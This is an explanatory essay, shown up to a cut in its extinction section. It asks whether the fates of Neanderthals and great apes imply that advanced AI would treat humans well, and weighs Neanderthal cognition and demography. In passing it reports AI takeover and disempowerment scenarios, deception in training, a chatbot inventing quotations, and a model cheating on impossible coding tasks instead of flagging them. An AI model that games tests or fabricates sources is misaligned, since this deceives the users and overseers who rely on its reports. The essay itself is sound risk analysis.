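# What the fate of other hominins and great apes implies for alignment by default

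## The argument and what would count as evidence for it

Alignment by default is the view that AI built by ordinary methods would treat humans well without a special solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Some people hold this view because they think more capable agents tend to share with weaker relatives or protect them, so machines far more capable than humans would probably do the same for their makers.

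*Homo sapiens* is the only species whose history can test that expectation. Until a few tens of thousands of years ago, it shared the Earth with other hominins, the members of the human branch after its split from chimpanzees and bonobos. These included the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia and the Denisovans, an Asian population that scientists know mainly from DNA. All of them disappeared, some after interbreeding with the ancestors of people alive today. The non-human great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) survive, but humans have sharply reduced most of their populations, while giving them some protection through laws and parks. Optimists and pessimists about AI can both cite this history, but whether it supports either view depends on premises that usually go unstated.

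### Two meanings of alignment by default

"Alignment by default" has a technical meaning, and the fate of the Neanderthals has no bearing on alignment in that sense. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a network trained only to predict its data may form a simple internal representation of human values, much as image networks form one of trees, because such a concept sums up the information that matters for predictions at a distance. He put the chance of that at about 70%. If developers then train the system further on noisy data about what people want, it can score well by using the representation it already has. This requires data good enough to point towards human values but too poor for the system to model how people collected the data and optimise for that instead. Wentworth put the chance of this second step at 10–20%, assuming the representation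 exists. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The failure he most expected was deception, meaning that training shapes the system to look right.

Others have since been more confident. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), argued from the behaviour of chatbots at the time, which followed their developers' intentions better as they grew more capable and whose visible reasoning was mostly honest. Commenters replied with counterexamples. One described a model that invented quotations from a document it could not read. Another pointed to Anthropic's own report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even with a prompt asking it to flag the problem instead. This dispute is about what networks learn from data and reward. Prehistory is not evidence for either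 side, because Neanderthals did not train *Homo sapiens*.

In its broader meaning, alignment by default is the hope that capable minds are generally benign to weaker ones. Only this meaning can be tested against the hominins and great apes. People express the hope more often than they argue for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) mentions in passing a belief that future AIs will be benevolent, as most humans are. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind differing opinions on AI risk, counted 20 optimistic chains of reasoning and 16 pessimistic ones on whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. One optimistic pattern is that superintelligent AI could neutralise threats humanity faces, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and so is more likely to save people from destroying themselves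 than to destroy them. This argument relies entirely on the AI's ability and doesn't explain why the AI would use that ability on humanity's behalf.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) comes closer to supplying the missing step. Van Belle lists eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and gives his subjective confidence in each, but acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence for them. He has low confidence that morality rises with consciousness. He also has low confidence in care for one's own bloodline, which he thinks may be a product of biology, and he doubts that humans could claim privileges as the AI's creators. He has high confidence that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans. The kinder principles that he rates highly rest on caution or prudence: sparing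 beings that might be sentient, preserving diversity in case it proves valuable, or treating humans well in the hope that a still more powerful successor will return the favour. Although Van Belle is fairly hopeful, he puts little trust in rising goodness or family feeling, the two mechanisms that an argument from human history would most naturally appeal to.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects the idea that intelligence brings the right goals with it. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. This is a strong reply to the claim that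 benevolence *necessarily* follows from intelligence, but it does not rule out the weaker claim that capable agents usually turn out benign. A historical record could provide evidence for or against that weaker claim.

### The protection argument and the displacement argument

The protection argument turns the hope into an inference from history. It seems to have no standard statement in print, least of all one that starts from the great apes, so any list of its premises is a reconstruction. A fair one has four:

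1. *Homo sapiens* was, or is, more capable than its relatives.
2. Those relatives kept their lives, their interests or their share of resources.
3. They did so because of human capability or their kinship with humans, and not through luck, remoteness or usefulness.
4. AI would stand to humans as humans stood to those relatives.

If all four hold, humans can expect to keep as much under AI as their relatives kept under them.

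Premise 1 is secure for the living apes, though archaeologists dispute how far *Homo sapiens* surpassed the Neanderthals in cognition. The capability in this premise belongs to groups of humans with accumulated technology, and it has grown enormously while human brains have stayed much the same. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating, which people exercise with the help of inherited culture and technology. He notes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

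Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. A weaker party's survival alone doesn't prove that its stronger neighbour is benevolent, because a selfish neighbour could also have reasons to let it survive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models one such reason. In the model, a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. If people can move to rival AIs, unrestrained theft drives them away and reduces the thief's future income. Even if people are trapped, the AI takes only part of what they produce, because taking more could leave it with less. The paper still lists the lack of any exit among the conditions under which humanity does badly. If the model is right, humans might keep a good deal under AI, but this would be because they are useful and so wouldn't support the protection argument.

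The displacement argument keeps premises 1 and 4, replaces premise 2 with the claim that the relatives lost their lives, interests or resources, and attributes the loss to human capability. Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives a short version in *The choice before us*. He writes that the last time humanity shared the planet with other minds that spoke and built technology was 40,000 years ago in ice-age Europe, and that those minds went extinct "wholly or in part due to the efforts of ours". *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) argues that tigers and gorillas now depend entirely on humans for their survival, and that AIs more intelligent than humans in every domain might disempower humans in the same way.

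The argument does not depend on AI bearing humans ill will. Bengio and colleagues prefer the comparison with an invasive species, which can crowd out a native species simply by being better at the same way of life. They think the comparison fits because developers design AI to do what people do, and they add that humans are causing a mass extinction without intending to.

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments differ only over what happened to our relatives and why, so several objections damage both equally. If Neanderthals were no less capable than *Homo sapiens*, both arguments lose a supporting case. Both are also weaker if AI's relation to humans is nothing like one primate's relation to another. Finally, both generalise from a single dominant species. Neanderthals, Denisovans and the great apes are different populations, but *Homo sapiens* was the stronger party every time, so their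 fates are closer to repeated observations of one agent than to independent trials.

The failure of one argument also does not establish the other. Suppose a cold spell killed an isolated Neanderthal population before *Homo sapiens* arrived. This case would support neither the optimist, because the population died out, nor the pessimist, because humans did not cause its extinction.

### The gorilla problem

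Russell named the best-known version of the comparison, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, that humans will build systems of superhuman intelligence, and that they therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

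Russell's gorilla example makes a different claim from the displacement argument, though the two are easily confused. It illustrates dependence: the gorillas' future depends on human decisions, whether generous or cruel, and the example would work just as well if gorillas were thriving. Russell also explains the danger differently, as coming from machines that competently pursue objectives people have specified badly. When the journalist Danny Fortson suggested in an interview that humans are the gorillas in this scenario, Russell declined to assume that machines would act as humans have acted towards other species. Evidence that humans had been kind to apes would therefore leave most of his case intact.

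Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee version of the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't confer control by itself, and something else about humans, perhaps culture that accumulates over generations, must be part of the explanation. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI. This counts against premise 4 and weakens the case for expecting AI to treat humans as humans have treated chimpanzees, whether by displacing them or by protecting them.

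### What the weaker party can keep

Premise 2 groups lives, interests and resources together, but some of these are often protected without the others, and at least four outcomes can be described as "being treated well".

Leaving descendants is an easy standard for a lineage to meet, because a population can meet it even as it disappears. After interbreeding, some of its DNA survives in another population, though nobody who belongs to the original one remains.

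A population can survive as a distinct group that reproduces itself. Conservationists track this with counts, which don't measure quality of life, so a species could survive by this measure even if it spent centuries in cages.

The stronger party weighs an individual animal's interests when it treats the animal's pain, hunger or confinement as a reason to act differently. This can also happen without the population surviving, as when keepers take great care of the last dozen members of a population that never recovers.

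The weaker party can also keep control of its future. Gorillas in a well-run park might grow in number and get veterinary care, but they would still lack that control, because a government could close the park. Russell's phrase about supremacy and autonomy refers to this kind of control. Carlsmith also treats its loss as a distinct matter. One premise of his argument is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and a further premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He is concerned with disempowerment that runaway systems impose on humans, and he does not assume that humans should always hold power.

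Most people who hope that AI will treat humans well want more than for humans to leave descendants, so it is a mistake to conclude from the Neanderthals' living descendants that humans will keep their institutions and freedoms. Pessimists can make the same kind of mistake by inferring human extinction from gorillas' lack of control. Humans could survive and be treated decently without being in control, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued over whether a very small amount of care from AI would be enough to secure this.

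### Reading the record, and the family tree

An observation supports the protection argument only to the extent that it is more likely if capability or kinship produces care than if neither does. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. An ape population that survives in a swamp that people had no use for would probably have survived in either case, so the ratio is close to one and the population is almost no evidence, whatever its size. The ratio is above one for a population that recovers because people gave up valuable land to protect it. Likewise, an extinction is evidence for displacement only if it is more likely with human power than without it.

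The two proposed causes of protection also imply different predictions. If capability produces care, humans should treat any given relative better as human power grows. If kinship produces care, humans should treat closer relatives better, with Neanderthals and Denisovans faring best, followed by chimpanzees and bonobos, then gorillas, then orangutans.

The tree is a simplification, because its branches kept exchanging genes and different genes have different histories. The conservation group Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe, in *News from Gorilla Genetics*, reports that for 30% of the western lowland gorilla genome, the gorilla sequence is closer to the human or the chimpanzee sequence than those two are to each other. On the other 70%, humans and chimpanzees are closer to each other, which makes chimpanzees humans' closer relatives overall. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Tracing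 the genetic histories of ghost apes*, describes a vanished ape population that contributed between 0.9% and 4.2% of bonobo genomes by mixing with bonobos between 377,000 and 637,000 years ago. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *New insights into the evolutionary history of gorillas* reports a similar contribution to eastern gorillas from an extinct gorilla population. No human-sized gap in capability separated these vanished apes from the apes that inherited their DNA, and there is no reason to suspect that they were protected out of kindness. The DNA that Neanderthals left in living humans is therefore also weak evidence that humans protected them.

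The date of the human branch in the timeline below comes from the palaeoanthropologist Bernard Wood's *Human evolution*. Dates without a named source are conventional round figures, and all the dates of splits have wide margins of error.

| Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–16 million years ago | The orangutan line separates from the line leading to the African apes and humans |
| 8–10 million years ago | The gorilla line separates |
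| 5–8 million years ago | The human line separates from that of chimpanzees and bonobos, on Wood's estimate |
| 1.5–2 million years ago | Chimpanzees and bonobos diverge, according to Hawks |
| 550,000–750,000 years ago | The line leading to *Homo sapiens* separates from the shared line of Neanderthals and Denisovans, who later part from each other |
| 300,000 years ago | Earliest fossils that researchers commonly assign to *Homo sapiens* |
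| 50,000 years ago | Last traces of *Homo floresiensis*, a small-bodied hominin of the Indonesian island of Flores |
| 40,000 years ago | Neanderthals disappear; the last date for Denisovans is uncertain |
| Today | One hominin species and seven species of non-human great ape: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, two gorillas and three orangutans |

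## How much more capable Homo sapiens was

Both the protection argument and the displacement argument depend on *Homo sapiens* having been more capable than its relatives. This could mean that individuals reasoned, planned or spoke better. It could also mean that groups did better because they had more people, kept in touch with their neighbours or inherited better techniques, even if their members were no cleverer.

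Individual Homo sapiens now seem to have been only slightly more capable than individual Neanderthals, if at all. There is a better case that Homo sapiens were more capable collectively, though the archaeological evidence is patchy. Humans are far more capable than the great apes, both individually and collectively.

### Estimating a brain from an empty skull

Brains rot, so researchers study the Neanderthal brain through endocasts, which are casts or digital models of the inner surface of the braincase. Neanderthal endocasts are slightly larger on average than those of living people, and longer and lower. Many researchers took that shape as a sign of weaker language, planning or memory.

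Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, tried to estimate the sizes of brain regions from fossil skulls. They made digital endocasts from CT scans of four Neanderthal and four early *Homo sapiens* skulls. From 1,185 MRI scans of living people, they built an average endocast with an average brain inside it and labelled 13 regions on that brain. Software calculated how to deform the average endocast to match each fossil one, and the team applied the same deformation to the average brain to get a volume for each region. This method assumes that a Neanderthal brain was a warped version of a modern one. To support this assumption, the team reported that warping a chimpanzee brain in the same way reproduces a bonobo brain well enough, even though those two species separated longer ago than humans and Neanderthals did.

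Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the groups. The clearest difference was in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps with movement, language and memory. The ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum averaged 0.127 in the Neanderthals, 0.135 in early *Homo sapiens* and 0.136 in living people. The Neanderthal cerebellum averaged 149 cubic centimetres, the same as in living people, but the ratio was lower because the rest of the brain was larger. Among about 1,100 living people, those with a large cerebellum for their brain size did slightly better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory. Kochiyama and colleagues suggested that the difference might have helped *Homo sapiens* to replace the Neanderthals.

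Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, compared such differences with those between people alive today. They used deformation mapping on MRI scans of Americans of European ancestry and Han Chinese. In 9 of the 13 regions, these two groups differed from each other by more than Neanderthals had differed from early *Homo sapiens* in the earlier work. Schoenemann and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the Neanderthal differences mattered for cognition and evolution should think the same of the differences between living Americans and Chinese, which hardly any researcher does.

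Press accounts differ on how many people the team compared. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* gives 100 per group, while *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* (Bowkett, 2026) gives 200. Either number is plenty for estimating an average. The Neanderthal sample is weaker because it has only four skulls, whose estimated cerebellums ranged from 106 to 182 cubic centimetres.

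Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests a further reason for caution. In *Sample sizes and population differences in brain template construction*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues built standard brains from American and Chinese scans. Software identified brain regions significantly less accurately when it used the other population's standard brain. All standard brains come from living people, so researchers studying a Neanderthal skull always have to use one from a different population.

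### What 0.14 standard deviations means

Schoenemann and colleagues calculated that the differences between the endocasts predict cognitive differences of 0.14 standard deviations or less. A gap of 0.14 standard deviations is about two points on an IQ-style scale. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, that gap puts the average Neanderthal at about the 44th percentile of *Homo sapiens*, and a randomly chosen *Homo sapiens* would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54% of the time.

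The predicted gap is so small because brain anatomy only weakly predicts ability. The strongest link in Kochiyama and colleagues' data was between the relative size of the cerebellum and scores on a test of attention and inhibition. Their statistics imply a correlation of about 0.13, so relative cerebellum size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. A relative size one standard deviation below average would predict a score only about 0.13 standard deviations below average.

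This weakness undermines the claim that a small cerebellum doomed the Neanderthals, but it also means that their intelligence could have differed from ours in ways that regional volumes don't reveal, for instance in how neurons connected. The figure of 0.14 is a prediction from anatomy that nobody can check by testing a Neanderthal. The 2026 paper establishes that skull measurements give no good reason to think Neanderthals were much less intelligent. Schoenemann goes further in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, saying he doubts anyone would detect a difference if Neanderthals were alive today.

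Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 reconstruction, told Scientific American that even a small average difference "could have evolutionary significance over many generations". According to McDonald (2026), in *Scientists share bombshell new claim as to why Neanderthals really died out*, Schoenemann's team accepts this in principle but doubts there was enough time. Taub (2026), in *Neanderthals Didn't Go Extinct Because Of Their Intelligence*, says the two populations overlapped in Europe for between 2,600 and 5,400 years.

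That is roughly 100 to 200 generations, long enough for small advantages to compound. A population that outgrew its neighbour by 2% per generation would grow sevenfold relative to it in 100 generations and about fiftyfold in 200. So the short overlap does not rule out Ogihara's suggestion, but there is no evidence that a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in attention, or in anything else, would have produced a growth advantage of that size.

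### Shape, genes and tools

Schoenemann and colleagues compared the volumes of brain regions, so their argument has less force against differences in overall shape. Philipp Gunz and colleagues reported in *Neandertal introgression sheds light on modern human endocranial globularity* that Neanderthals and modern humans had endocasts of similar volume but distinct shape. (Introgression is the lasting entry of DNA from one population into another through interbreeding.) Modern braincases are rounder, with bulging sides and more room for the cerebellum. Gunz and colleagues also found that parts of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, are relatively larger in modern humans, whereas Kochiyama and colleagues saw no difference in the frontal regions. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018), a guide to Gunz and colleagues' paper,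 states that every living human's braincase differs in shape from a Neanderthal's. The difference in shape therefore falls outside the variation among living people, unlike most of the differences in volume.

It is much harder to say what a rounder brain does better. Gunz's team looked for clues in about 4,500 living people, some of whom carry fragments of Neanderthal DNA that make their braincases very slightly less round. These fragments lie near genes involved in producing neurons and insulating nerve fibres. Each fragment has only a subtle effect, and the team did not measure how well the carriers think.

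Laboratory experiments come closer to showing a mechanism. The Scientist's *Mutation Linked to Difference Between Human and Neanderthal Brains* describes work on TKTL1, a protein whose modern and Neanderthal versions differ in a single building block. Researchers tested both versions in fetal human brain tissue, mice, ferrets and brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and concluded that the modern version leads to more neurons in the frontal part of the developing cortex. Roberto Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version. Other researchers have put the Neanderthal form of a gene called NOVA1 into organoids, but Goldfield explains in *The Neanderthal Brain* that this work is at an early stage and can't yet show how a Neanderthal brain functioned. Organoids have no body or childhood, so a change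 in their growth is only weak evidence of a change in thought.

Genetic studies of language give mixed evidence on how much more capable *Homo sapiens* was. *Molecular archaeology of human cognitive traits* (Kaczanowska, Ganglberger and colleagues, 2022) found signs that language and strategic thinking evolved together in the lineage leading to modern humans. It traced the earliest genetic signs of language to a hominin ancestor that lived between 7.4 and 1.7 million years ago. A study led by Jacob Michaelson of University of Iowa Health Care, published in April 2026, found that modern humans share genetic innovations for complex language with Neanderthals. The two studies could both be right if Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* inherited the same foundations for language and *Homo sapiens* later added to them.

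Living people also provide a rough test of whether Neanderthal genes impair a modern brain. Mostly they don't seem to, and Hawks, in *Many people have a little Neandertal in the brain*, describes them as "plug-and-play replacements" for the modern versions. But the sample is biased, because natural selection has had well over a thousand generations to remove the harmful ones. Single variants also don't show what the original brain was like. Hashemi (2026), in *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size*, reports that a variant carried by about 20% of people with European ancestry is associated with a smaller occipital lobe, the region that processes visual information. Yet Kochiyama and colleagues found that this region was larger in Neanderthals than in early *Homo sapiens*.

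Tools and other remains are more direct evidence of behaviour than genes are, but archaeologists disagree about them too. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the evidence behind claims that Neanderthals had worse weapons, hunting methods or minds than modern humans. According to Vence, in *Not So Different*, they found little to support the idea that modern humans were intellectually superior. ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Reveal a Surprise About Neanderthal Intelligence* lists signs that Neanderthals lit fires with tools, brewed medicines and glue, tailored clothes and made abstract art.

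Thomas Wynn, Karenleigh Overmann and Frederick Coolidge replied to this argument in *The false dichotomy* (2015). They think some colleagues treat "indistinguishable" and "inferior" as the only options, when two kinds of human might have differed in ways that natural selection could act on, including in how they thought. This is a fair correction, and the archaeological record does contain differences. Carved figurines, bone flutes and eyed needles come almost entirely from *Homo sapiens* sites.

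But biology alone doesn't easily explain the timing of those objects. Two of the early *Homo sapiens* skulls in the 2018 reconstruction, from Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel, are around 100,000 years old and already show the relatively large cerebellum. The people buried there used stone tools much like those of Neanderthals in the same region. Figurines and flutes came more than 50,000 years later. If brains had changed long before technology did, then much of the later difference probably came from knowledge that groups had accumulated.

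### Numbers and connections

The best-supported advantage of *Homo sapiens* may be that its groups knew more of their neighbours. Pearce argues in *Neanderthals and Homo sapiens* that modern humans kept up ties with more people, over greater distances, than Neanderthals of the same period did. Archaeologists infer such ties largely from how far stone and shells travelled from their sources. Hunter-gatherers live scattered over large areas and may not see their allies for months, so a wide network takes effort to maintain. But it lets people move in with friends elsewhere when the local hunt fails.

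Pearce also links these networks to the brain. One theory holds that Neanderthals devoted more of their brains to vision, which left less for social relationships. National Geographic describes the method behind the theory, a new way of analysing skulls, as somewhat controversial. The larger occipital region that Kochiyama and colleagues reported in Neanderthals fits the claim about vision, but it is not evidence that less of the brain was left for social relationships. Pearce also argues that life in a large network would have influenced how brains developed. If so, differences between individuals could result from differences between groups, which would make individual and group capability hard to distinguish.

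Numbers can improve technology even when individuals are identical. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich showed how in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies turn out worse than the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so a few lucky or inventive learners surpass their model. Average skill then changes in each generation by

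Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the skill lost in copying. The second grows with population size, because with more learners, someone is more likely to improve on the original. If the typical loss is six times the spread (β), skill rises by about 1.5β per generation in a population of 1,000. In a population of 100 equally clever people, it falls by about 0.8β, and they gradually lose skills their ancestors had. The break-even point is about 230 people.

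In this model *N* counts the people who can learn from one another, so links between groups matter as much as headcount. Ten isolated bands of 100 don't have the advantage of a connected population of 1,000. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the model's relevance in 2016, arguing that population size does not reliably predict how complex the tools of recent hunter-gatherers are. Henrich's equation therefore shows that a collective advantage could have arisen without any difference in intelligence, but not that it did.

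Genetic evidence suggests that late Neanderthals were few. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* uses DNA passed down through mothers to estimate their effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. It reports that this size fell sharply from about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. Not all late Neanderthals were isolated, since Archaeology's *Genomes of Europe's Last Neanderthals Analyzed* (2026) describes an individual from Les Cottés in France with genetic connections to Neanderthals outside western Europe. *Homo sapiens* was also spreading through Europe during those years, so the low numbers could have made the Neanderthals weak or could have resulted from the newcomers' arrival.

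Schoenemann and colleagues favour an explanation of this collective kind. They attribute the replacement to population numbers and to interbreeding that diluted Neanderthal ancestry, perhaps because of cultural differences, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* Their brain scans are evidence against one rival explanation, a large difference in innate intelligence, but not against the others.

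### The gap with the great apes

It is much clearer that *Homo sapiens* was more capable than the living apes. By 150,000 years ago both Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had brains of more than 1,400 cubic centimetres, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, according to *Discover* magazine. Live Science's *Human and Neanderthal brains have a surprising 'youthful' quality in common* describes a pattern in the evolution of the brain's lobes that, among primates, only humans and Neanderthals share.

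Experiments comparing children with apes reveal more about what the difference consists of than size does. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct on tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool, and the orangutans averaged 59%. The children averaged 74% on tasks about the social world, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a pointing finger, while both ape species scored around 35%.

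The design probably favoured the children on the social tasks, since a human ran the tests and the apes had to read a member of another species. On the physical tasks, toddlers were about level with adult and young chimpanzees, even though they will grow up to be vastly more capable than any chimpanzee. Their early advantage is in how well they learn from other people.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and releasing a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. The children who did well had usually received help.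 Children taught each other, copied each other and shared rewards, which the chimpanzees and capuchins hardly did.

The human advantage over apes is therefore largely collective too, but it depends on an individual ability to learn from others, which apes have much more weakly. A chimpanzee population, however large, would not move very far up Henrich's curve. Carlsmith's remark that a lone human without tools might fare worse than a chimpanzee is consistent with this. Unlike chimpanzees, Neanderthals made glue and tailored clothing, skills that people ordinarily learn from others.

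### Two readings of a small Neanderthal gap

If Neanderthals were nearly the equals of *Homo sapiens*, their disappearance can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the Neanderthals' fate is weak evidence about what happens between very unequal minds, because their abilities overlapped with those of Homo sapiens. Their disappearance would then resemble the replacement of one human society by another more than it resembles the relation of humans to gorillas. Neither the protection argument nor the displacement argument could draw much on the Neanderthals, and nearly all the evidence about large gaps would have to come from the great apes. The apes would therefore be the main case to study for anyone who expects AI to surpass humans by a wide margin.

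On the other reading, the small gap makes the case more worrying. If people with nearly the same minds as Homo sapiens vanished within a few thousand years of contact, a modest collective advantage may be enough to displace a rival. The displacement argument would then apply even without a superintelligence, to a population of AI systems that was more numerous than humans or better at passing on what it had learned.

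This second reading is a stronger claim than the first because it requires the collective advantage to have caused the disappearance. That advantage must also count as capability. If *Homo sapiens* had larger numbers because its ancestors came from a bigger or more fertile region, much of the advantage came from geography, and the case shows that a larger population can absorb or outlast a smaller one whatever their abilities. If the numbers came from better techniques for getting food or wider alliances, the pessimist's inference is sound, though limited. The archaeological evidence doesn't yet settle which explanation is right, and both factors could easily have contributed.

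The survival of the apes and the extinction of the Neanderthals don't establish that a wide gap in ability is safer for the weaker party than a narrow one. Neanderthals were closer to *Homo sapiens* in ability than apes were, but they also competed with them more directly. They hunted the same animals in the same valleys, while most apes lived in forests that people, until recently, had less use for. Because the two cases differ in both ability and competition, comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

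## How the Neanderthals, Denisovans and other hominins disappeared

The displacement argument requires that *Homo sapiens* caused the other hominins to disappear, and did so through superior capability. There is good evidence that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, but little agreement on how. It is uncertain even when the Denisovans and the small hominins of the Asian islands disappeared.

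### Dates and overlap

In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues dated material from about 40 sites between Russia and Spain. They concluded that the Neanderthals' characteristic stone tools went out of use between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, and estimated that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Later finds have lengthened that estimate. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) place early *Homo sapiens* in that region from around 47,000 years ago, which makes the overlap about 7,000 years, or roughly 250 generations.

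In any one valley, the overlap could have been much shorter or absent. *Homo sapiens* reached northern Spain only about 42,000 years ago, and radiocarbon dates for bone tools from Belgium suggest that the two groups never lived there at the same time. *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia* (Haws et al., 2020) describes a cave in Portugal that *Homo sapiens* may have used while Neanderthals still lived nearby. The paper reports no evidence of direct contact, and other archaeologists dispute the early date.

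Dates this old are easy to get wrong. A 40,000-year-old bone retains less than 1% of its original radiocarbon. If modern carbon from glue or varnish makes up 1% of the sample, the bone will appear to be about 33,000 years old. Contamination probably made a Neanderthal bone from Goyet, a cave in Belgium, look too young. It was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, but according to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, its maternal DNA is identical to that of another Goyet bone dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago.

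The timing of the extinction suggests that *Homo sapiens* played a part. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia since at least 430,000 years ago. If they were equally likely to die out at any time after that, the chance that they would do so in the 7,000 years after *Homo sapiens* arrived was under 2%. This calculation is crude, because *Homo sapiens* had entered Neanderthal territory before without staying, and might have succeeded this time because the Neanderthals were already dwindling and leaving good land empty.

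### Too few to last

The simplest explanation does not involve *Homo sapiens*. Krist Vaesen, who had disputed the relevance of Henrich's model, tested this explanation with colleagues in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019). They simulated starting populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 Neanderthals for up to 10,000 years, with software that conservation biologists use to predict the fate of endangered species. They based the birth and death rates on those of living hunter-gatherers.

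Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population in the model. The team then added Allee effects, the problems that arise when people are so thinly spread that they struggle to find mates. Populations of up to 1,000 could then die out if no more than a quarter of the women gave birth in a given year. With random swings in births and deaths as well, even a population of 5,000 could die out.

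So small numbers could have been enough, but if a population of a few thousand can die out within 10,000 years, it is surprising that Neanderthals lasted for about 400,000. The likely explanation is that local populations often died out and neighbours resettled the land. We would then also need to explain why nobody resettled it the last time. One obvious possibility is that *Homo sapiens* was already living there. Vaesen and colleagues accept that newcomers could have made inbreeding and Allee effects worse.

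Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, added climate and geography. Their model simulates individuals moving around a map of Spain and Portugal between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, with each square scored for how well people could live there. The team derived the Neanderthals' scores from reconstructed climate and the locations of 99 sites with Neanderthal-era tools. The outcome depends heavily on how many people good land can support and how fast the population grows when it has room. The population shrinks if density falls so low that people can't find mates. For each setting, the team ran 1,000 simulations with slightly different inputs.

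In simulation runs where good land could support three people per 100 square kilometres and the population could grow by up to 5% a year, the Neanderthals survived both severe cold phases of the period, though the second nearly halved their numbers. When the limits were one person per 100 square kilometres and 1% growth, typically only about 100 people survived, in refuges along the coast. They died out completely in 10% of these runs and fell below 50 people in 60%, mostly during the first cold phase, before *Homo sapiens* reached Iberia.

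Shao and colleagues think the Neanderthals were probably already declining for demographic reasons, and that cold then broke up the networks in which they found mates. Part of this reasoning is circular. The simulation's high setting best matched the locations of archaeological sites, but the team judged it improbable because such a resilient population would have survived, and the Neanderthals died out. That inference works only if nothing missing from the simulation killed them, and these runs did not include *Homo sapiens*.

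### The DNA of the last Neanderthals

Two genetic studies from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other on whether late Neanderthals were in poor genetic shape.

*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, by Charoula Fotiadou and colleagues, compared maternal DNA from 59 Neanderthals of all periods. Of the 22 late ones, 20 belong to a single lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, while older Neanderthals belong to several. Archaeological sites suggest that Neanderthals became concentrated in southern France during a glacial period and afterwards spread across Europe again. Most late Neanderthals therefore seem to descend from people who survived the cold in one refuge.

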